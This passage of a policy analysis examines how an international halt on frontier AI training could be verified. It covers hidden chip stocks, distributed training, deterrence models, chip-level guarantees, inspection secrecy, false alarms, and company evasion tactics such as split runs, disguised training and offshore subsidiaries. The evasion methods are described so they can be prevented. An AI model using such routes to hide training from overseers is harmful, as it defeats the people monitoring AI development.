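Production figures put an upper limit on how many chips anyone could hide. Of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 4.5 million, including the Chinese share, are not attributed to a named owner in Epoch AI's list. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but about a million of these, and they take that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

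The bound is probably far too high for a single site. A million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the missing chips are probably scattered among many unrelated owners.

But the bound could also be too low, because sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is now. A government could secretly take 50,000 H100-equivalents from a company that had bought them legally. They would make up only 0.3 percent of the 15.7 million with a named owner, and the records would still look right.

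Smuggling makes the records less reliable too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Indictments and investigative journalism point to nearly 300,000, less than half of that central estimate. Some of the rest may still appear in the records under the first buyer's name. If China joined a halt, the smuggled chips would be tempting to leave undeclared as a reserve, because their owners already have practice hiding them.

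Inspectors could also estimate how many chips a country needs for its known AI services and compare that with the number it appears to have bought. ChinaTalk published two independent estimates for China, one of each kind, and both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement makes the total more credible but doesn't help much with finding a secret site, because an error of 5 percent would be 140,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill a very large site.

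### Many small sites instead of one

A government that couldn't hide one large data centre might scatter its chips among thousands of small sites and link them over the internet. The MIRI draft always prohibited this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban was hard to enforce. An inspector who found one cluster below the 16-chip limit couldn't easily prove that it belonged to a network if its owner denied it.

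That post reviews research on distributed training and presents a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks. As a result, MIRI added a memory limit to the draft, which now requires any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to register even if its chips are slow. MIRI calculates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would visit each of the network's tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that the operation could stay secret.

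That argument is fairly convincing for a frontier-scale model. But MIRI hadn't published the full research when the post appeared in April, so outsiders couldn't check the simulator. The argument also doesn't rule out secret training that reaches the draft's own limit. One cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach it, but three linked clusters would take about eight months if linking them didn't slow them down, and a government could surely hide three clusters of that size in basements.

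### How long could a secret project last?

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has modelled secret projects for Plan A, its 2026 scenario of a deal between the United States and China. *Additional research for Plan A* gives the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group is 80 percent confident in that range, assuming that the American side is also competent.

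Those percentages of the stock at the end of 2025 come to about 20,000 to 283,000 H100-equivalents. The larger pool could finish the 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about seven weeks. This conversion is rough because the forecasters had a later year and a much larger stock in mind. Their estimate also leaves out the chance that somebody discovers the project after the deal begins.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's more comforting view that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. A project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. That estimate does not cover how long the project could stay hidden. It is much longer than seven weeks because it includes the research that leads up to a dangerous system, while the seven weeks cover a single training run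 by people who already know what to do.

The decade may also be too optimistic for a halt. Under Plan A, the declared projects keep improving their models. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast discussion of the plan, write that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with them. In a full halt, the declared projects stop improving their models, so a covert project needs much less progress to overtake them.

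Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how long a hidden site would escape discovery. If inspectors had a steady 30 percent chance each year of finding a given site, one with 20,000 H100-equivalents would have about an even chance of lasting the two years it needs to finish its run. A site with 283,000 would need only seven weeks, and would finish before discovery 95 percent of the time. To have an even chance of finding the larger site within those seven weeks, inspectors would need an annual detection rate above 99 percent. They would do better to look for it while the government was still gathering chips and building, which takes longer and involves more outsiders than the run.

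## Set monitoring strong enough that cheating does not pay

Inspectors can't guarantee that they will find every hidden site, but they may not need to, because a government won't pursue a secret project if it expects to end up worse off. Modeling the decision as a game between two governments shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating.

Let T be a government's payoff from cheating that nobody detects, C its payoff when both sides comply, and R its payoff from the race that follows if its rival detects the breach and restarts. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth pR + (1 − p)T on average. Complying is worth C, so cheating doesn't pay when

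p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

In the worked example at a danger of 0.15, T is 70, C is 40 and R is 27.5. The chance of detection must then be at least 30/42.5, or 71 percent. If the other parties also penalize a cheater they catch by 30 points, R falls to −2.5 and the required chance drops to 30/72.5, or 41 percent.

| Perceived danger | T | C | R | Detection needed | With a penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
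| 0.05 | 90 | 40 | 42.5 | No level is enough | 65% |
| 0.10 | 80 | 40 | 35 | 89% | 53% |
| 0.15 | 70 | 40 | 27.5 | 71% | 41% |
| 0.20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 40 | 12.5 | 27% | 15% |

The more danger a government sees, the less inspection it takes to deter it from cheating. At a perceived danger of 0.05, inspection alone is useless because the government would rather have everyone race than have everyone halt. The 65 percent in the last column therefore matters only if that government has already joined.

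### Catching a cheat before breakout

These figures assume that the race after detection starts level, but a cheater that has been training in secret starts ahead. At a danger of 0.15, a race that the cheater wins with probability w is worth 85w − 15 points to it, which equals the 40 points from compliance when w is about 0.65. If inspectors find the project after its chance of winning has passed 65 percent, the cheater still does better than if it had complied, so without a penalty even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Detection therefore helps only if it comes before breakout and leaves the other parties time to respond.

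Without a penalty, inspectors need a 71 percent chance of finding the project before breakout. If they are equally likely to find it in any month, their average detection time can be at most about four-fifths of the breakout time. A hidden pool of 20,000 H100-equivalents needs two years for a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so inspectors would have to find it in about 20 months on average. A pool of 283,000 needs seven weeks, so they would have to average about six weeks. With the penalty of 30, a 41 percent chance is enough, and inspectors could take nearly twice the breakout time on average. The roughly even chance of discovery within two years in the earlier example is therefore sufficient only with a penalty.

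The parties' own delays also shorten the time available for detection. If they need six months to restart their training programmes, detecting a two-year breakout is useful only in its first 18 months.

An earlier model shows how a penalty can be too small to deter cheating. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a race of many rounds in which careless developers move faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In each round, monitors may catch a careless developer, who then earns nothing for that round. In a short race, this penalty hardly matters because the final prize is so much larger than one round's income. When careless developers moved 1.5 times as fast and faced a 60 percent risk of a setback, carelessness took over the simulated population despite a 50 percent chance of discovery in every round. In a long race, the income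 from each round matters more and monitoring becomes decisive.

Han and colleagues also tested a longer penalty, which removed the income from every later round. It worked as well as perfect detection in the long race but still changed nothing in the short race. The model is only a loose guide to a halt, because its developers choose between careful and careless work and can't stop developing. Still, a government a few months from superintelligence is in something like the short race, and losing some trade probably wouldn't deter it.

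### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

The deterrence condition leaves out the cost of monitoring, which may be more than the parties will pay. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds that cost and asks how long a pause can last when the world's stock of chips keeps growing.

Gan, an economist, models a leader and a follower who is six months behind. Each values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. They share control equally unless one of them advances alone and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, which gives these payoffs:

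| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance if they have no agreement. The leader proposes an agreement with a set monitoring intensity, which is the average number of findings inspectors would make per month if a country were cheating. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country's payoff falls by 27 times the intensity, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. When inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

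With these payoffs, the chance of detection must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. The leader needs detection to happen before the follower catches up, which takes 12 months at the start of the pause. That is twice the follower's lag, because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. A 32 percent chance over 12 months requires 0.032 findings per month, or an average wait of 31 months for a finding. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Any monitoring intensity between 0.032 and 0.056 can support an agreement, and both countries prefer the lowest because it costs the least.

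During the pause, both countries' AI stays where it is, but compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
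| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Both countries would pay for it until month 18.9, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the date moves to month 25.5.

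Evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it therefore takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the two can't agree at the baseline cost. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last date falls to month 10.8.

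Too much danger can also undermine the agreement by making the threat to restart less credible. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the scenario behind the model, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than start that race. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

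The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The mechanism is more persuasive, with two qualifications. First, Gan treats overtaking a paused leader as decisive, but in the simulation a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the final stage first. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Second, the window shrinks because the parties keep adding chips. If they also capped the stock, catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months, though better algorithms would still shorten it in practice.

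Monitoring just strong enough to deter a government that weighs the odds correctly is also poor protection against one that misjudges them. At Gan's threshold, a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings per month, roughly three and a half times the rate either country would pay for.

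### Chips that report and chips that refuse

A cheater's gain also depends on how quickly its rivals can drop their own restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips fitted with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has done. In a verification agreement, the chips only report, and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and all or most parties must sign any change to the rules.

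Aarne and Petrie think that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset agreement, although the latter sounds safer, because the first defector would gain a smaller advantage. Under a verification agreement, the other side can restart as soon as it detects the breach. Under a ruleset agreement, a state that has secretly found a way round the locks can race while they still restrict its rivals' chips.

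They set the value of cooperation at 1 and treat losing the race and catastrophe as equally bad, at 0. If U is the value of winning, d the chance of catastrophe in a race and w the first defector's chance of winning, the agreement is stable when

U(1 − d)w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds only if the first defector has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. That leaves a comfortable margin if detection is quick, because the race then starts nearly level. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, and even a small head start is enough to break the agreement. If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, no head start makes defection worthwhile. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/U, where U is the value of winning, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5.) The paper acknowledges that states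 would probably rather lose to other people than suffer a catastrophe, which makes defection more tempting than these figures imply.

Verification alone becomes unstable if a short breach could be decisive, because the chips can still do forbidden work and a state that expected to win before anyone could react would have a strong reason to try. Aarne and Petrie argue that with nearly instant verification, the state would have to succeed within hours, which they consider implausible at present. Detection would then be that fast, but governments may take much longer to act on it. A tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025 could finish a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a week.

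### What inspections give away

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven. An essay in War on the Rocks treats this dispute as a lesson for AI. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, which also gave them a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

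Suppose that one of the year's suspicious tremors is a test and that inspectors choose at random which sites to visit. Seven visits give them at least a 71 percent chance of finding the test if there are nine or fewer such tremors, while three visits do so only if there are four or fewer. The same arithmetic applies to suspected data centres, so intelligence that narrows the list of sites can partly replace access.

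Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. According to War on the Rocks, AI data centres fall between the two. They are large and visible, but the same cluster may serve customers, spies and the army. An inspector who checks its chips, cables and workloads can also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its compute and which sites matter to its security.

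Better monitoring can also expose more secrets. Software that picks out a forbidden training run from power and network records could also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. An inspected government has to worry about what a rival will extract from stored records with the tools available in ten years. The essay considers an agreement that requires large training runs to be declared but lets development continue. A full halt should leave fewer commercial secrets to steal, because laboratories would no longer be training new frontier models, but monitoring it would expose just as much about military uses of existing models.

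Gan leaves out the cost of exposed secrets. In that model, an agreement can't start if each unit of monitoring costs more than 47, and the baseline price is 27. Exposed secrets would therefore rule out an agreement if they added more than 20 per unit, about three-quarters of the price of the inspections themselves. In the worked example at a danger of 0.15, a mutual halt is worth 12.5 points more to a government than a mutual race, so it would rather race than accept inspections that lower its payoff by more than that.

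### Checks that keep secrets

The usual reply is that inspectors could check compliance without seeing the secrets. A War on the Rocks essay calls the property this requires "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and that the inspected side can confirm what left the building. The essay concludes that filterability remains conjecture when the adversary is a state.

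Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive because they let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing its weights, but they are too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving how a finished model performs on an auditor's questions takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times cover only the main operations. More importantly for a halt, the proof covers only a model the developer has chosen to declare, and it can't show that no other model exists.

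Proving an entire training run is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

Simpler devices may arrive sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable entering or leaving a cluster and recording a short cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data for any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it, so the operator couldn't alter the record afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues have no demonstration device yet, but expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

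A power sensor reveals even less about a chip's work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor clamped to the power supply of an Nvidia H200, comparing its readings with recordings of permitted work. The system raised an alarm a median of 3 seconds after a training episode began, which is fast enough for any treaty. But the test used only one chip running a very small model, and a data centre has thousands of chips working together.

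The monitoring methods that are ready now are intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly judges that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round monitoring devices on or near the chips until engineers make substantial progress.

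For a halt in the next year or two, governments would therefore have to accept more exposure than they would under the privacy-preserving designs. They could limit it by building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends, so that inspectors can look closely at the AI data centres without seeing the other sites. Negotiators could also start with the checks that offer the most assurance for the least intrusion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) informally ranks 28 candidates by weighing their effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy.

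### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is correct. But inspectors will sometimes accuse a government that has complied, which weakens deterrence because compliance no longer guarantees the benefits of a halt. If, at a danger of 0.15, a complying government has a 20 percent chance of a false accusation that sets off a race, its payoff from compliance falls from 40 to 37.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 71 to 76 percent.

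Automatic penalties make false alarms more damaging. If an accused government also loses 30 points whether or not it is guilty, the payoff from compliance falls to 31.5, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 41 to 53 percent. If the chance of a false accusation exceeds 29 percent, the government would rather race than join the halt.

Most accusations may be false even when inspectors are fairly good. If one government in ten cheats, and inspectors catch 71 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse 20 percent of the others, an accused government has a 28 percent chance of being guilty. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also accuses it, that chance rises to 58 percent. It seems sensible to respond to a first alarm by inspecting again rather than racing, but checking takes time. In Gan's example, a one-month delay before the leader restarts moves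 the last workable date of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

Automated sensors would produce many more alarms to check. Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 20,000 chips with separate sensors would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. If each lasted a minute, roughly 38 chips would be in alarm at any moment. Inspectors could ignore scattered alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips set them off together, as a large training run would. A harmless software update might do the same, so operators would have to announce updates in advance.

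Even a correct finding of cheating need not end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think the parties could recover from a small breach if it hadn't given the cheater much of a lead. Discovering one secret data centre would make everyone suspect others, but the offender could win back some trust by temporarily accepting unusually intrusive inspections. A government that had honestly lost track of some chips would find it hard to prove its innocence. If the chips needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working, the parties could refuse to renew it for the missing ones, and their location would matter much less.

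## Keep companies from evading the halt at home

Private firms own or rent most of the world's AI chips, so a government that signs a halt is largely promising that these firms will comply. If it can't account for some of its chips, a company may be responsible. The government can send police and tax inspectors into the firms' offices, which no foreign power can do. Corporate evasion should be easier to deter than a breach by the state itself, provided the government wants to stop it.

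### Why a company would cheat

Anthropic's October 2026 S-1, the prospectus that an American company publishes before selling shares to the public, shows how much a frontier laboratory has at stake. Revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter alone it was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A draft of the prospectus said the company needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

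A halt wouldn't necessarily destroy that revenue, because customers abandon an old model mainly when someone releases a better one. If every company stopped, Anthropic's customers would have nothing better to move to, and Anthropic would save the cost of training a successor. But if one rival kept going in secret, Anthropic might lose most of its income within a year. Companies may face an assurance game much like the one between frightened governments, and a rumour that a competitor is cheating could do more damage than the halt.

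Debts and long contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic has agreed to pay for $475 billion of computing over the next decade and can't cancel most of those agreements, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55 percent of third-quarter revenue. A halt on training would leave Anthropic paying for chips that it could use only to serve customers.

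A government could weaken this motive by suspending companies' payments for chips that the halt leaves idle. The loss would fall on the chips' owners, who have debts of their own. SpaceX, for example, has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Taxpayers might have to cover part of the loss, which would be unpopular but probably cheaper than policing companies that are going bankrupt.

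### What laboratories have promised, and when they stop

Under the early versions of its safety policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, and blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

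Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

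Anthropic's policy doesn't promise a delay when a careless rival is close behind, and an executive who suspected a competitor of breaking the halt would think the company was in that situation. The policy was never meant to govern conduct under a treaty, and in it Anthropic says that outside bodies should judge developers' safety arguments. But its logic suggests that companies would comply only while they could see others complying. Anthropic had also revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so a government shouldn't treat any version as a lasting commitment.

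The pauses of 2026 were real but limited, and outsiders had little means of checking them.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of its newest model before release | A little over two weeks | OpenAI; it promised outside evaluators only in September |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | While it put new safeguards in place | OpenAI |
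| OpenAI, September | Most training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | OpenAI; it had promised evaluators that month |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic and the outside evaluators it had begun to admit |
| Anthropic, November | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | The same |

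The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes OpenAI's two-week pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Amodei at length, gives the terms of Anthropic's delay. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January. The company has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

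Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, in which case the waits would add 84 days in all. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days per model, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations.

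Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders might react quite differently to a halt with no end date.

### The call to slow down

Even executives who want to slow down have not asked for a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step he commits Anthropic to taking alone is giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked. Limits agreed between companies would come later and need the US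 government to waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors.

24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that Amodei thinks a broader slowdown or temporary stop is unlikely soon, because it would be hard to verify and someone might cheat. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in January he had agreed that he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. thezvi's critique, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say plainly whether he'd want an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would help a government planning a halt decide whether a company needs reassurance about its rivals or needs monitoring because it opposes the halt.

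Many of the people who would have to do the forbidden work are uneasy about it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

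OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed it. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Elon Musk backed Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under a halt, a company that continued its research and only withheld the results from the public would be breaking the rules, because an unreleased model can still help to build the next one.

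### Ways round the rules

A company could rent chips abroad through a firm that doesn't carry its name. To prevent this, governments can require cloud providers to check who ultimately owns each customer and to report large orders, much as banks must. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so a rule that also applied to their foreign sites would cover most of what anyone could rent. The rule would work less well when compute is resold through several firms, because the original provider knows only the firm it sells to directly. A provider that has its own chips and is based in a country outside the agreement could ignore the rule.

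A company could also split a run. If the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it could divide a 10<sup>25</sup> run into eleven smaller ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. The obvious control is to count all the compute that went into a model and its ancestors. A chip registry that groups chips by their ultimate owner would help auditors check whether the declared runs account for all the hours those chips ran. Distillation makes an ancestor's compute much harder to count, because the new model inherits none of the old one's weights and the company can present it as unrelated.

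Training disguised as ordinary service may be the hardest form of evasion to prevent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Generating those attempts can take up most of the computing, and it is inference, the same process used to serve customers. Auditors could use a company's customer bills to estimate how many chips it needs, then compare that with how many it is running. If paying customers need 60,000 chips and the company is running 100,000, it should have to explain the other 40,000. They might be serving free users or running safety tests, but a company could also claim this to hide training.

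Volkswagen deceived its regulators in a similar way for about six years. Software in its diesel cars detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and applied the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The cars kept passing official tests until researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of a few on the road with portable instruments. Engineers inside the company had known for years. Auditors of a halt should therefore choose when to measure, and do it during normal operation without the company knowing.

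American auditors would start with little information. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies don't have to disclose most of what outsiders would need to know about how far AI already automates their research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to report confidentially on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. That would help, but companies would still write the reports themselves. thezvi worries that a developer could easily game them, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety document to satisfy a California law and another to govern itself.

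Embedded evaluators could check more than paperwork, since they would see the training systems running. thezvi says that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator at headquarters also won't see chips that a subsidiary has rented on another continent.

Employees might report a company that evades the halt. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches anonymously and to more than one person, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But those reports go to executives and the board, and the company says only that it "may" tell the public about a confirmed and serious breach. A halt would need a way for employees to report directly to the government, and probably a reward for doing so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases.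 Suppose that fifty employees know about a forbidden run, and that a reward raises each one's chance of reporting it in a given year from 1 to 5 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that the run stays secret for the year falls from 61 to 8 percent. A company would respond by telling fewer people and choosing those with the most valuable shares.

### When the researchers leave

A company could also move the work to a subsidiary in a non-party country and send staff there. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. A few hundred of them might be enough to restart a frontier project if the host government supplied the chips. Customs officers who can stop a shipment of chips can't stop engineers from taking what they know abroad. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan left a Dutch employer for Pakistan, taking centrifuge designs that became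 the basis of Pakistan's uranium enrichment.

Parties could apply the halt's prohibitions to their citizens anywhere in the world. The United States has had a similar rule for chips since October 2022, when it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some firms withdrew their American staff within days. The rule worked quickly because those employees wanted to be able to go home. A rule against AI work would have less effect on the many researchers at American laboratories who are citizens of other countries, or on anyone willing to change nationality. Prosecutors would also have to gather evidence in a country whose government had no reason to cooperate.

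Paying researchers to stay may work better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that funded civilian projects for former weapons scientists. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Many of them could work on controlling advanced AI, which the halt is supposed to allow time for. A wealthy country outside the agreement could still outbid its members for the few researchers it most wanted, and money won't keep a researcher who thinks the halt is a mistake from leaving.

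### Fines and the gain from cheating

Current penalties are small compared with these revenues. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

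The European Union's AI Act goes further. It allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For Anthropic, 3 percent of 2025 revenue is about $138 million, or 18 hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate. None of these laws forbids a large training run, so a halt would need its own offence and penalty.

To deter a company from cheating, a fine must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection, though it can be smaller if a court also confiscates the profit. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $67.2 billion, Anthropic's third-quarter pace, passes off a forbidden upgrade as a routine improvement. If the upgrade raised revenue by 10 percent for a year and half of the increase were profit, the company would gain about $3.4 billion. A fine of 3 percent of that year's revenue would be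 $2.0 billion, so cheating would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed | Fine needed if the company also forfeits the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.4 billion (5% of revenue) | None |
| 50% | $6.7 billion (10%) | $3.4 billion (5%) |
| 20% | $16.8 billion (25%) | $13.4 billion (20%) |

The 10 percent is a guess, and the true gain could be far larger. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, so a breach that raised its value by only 1 percent would be worth $15 billion to its shareholders. A founder who expected to reach superintelligence first might not care about a fine, and a court cannot collect more than a company owns.

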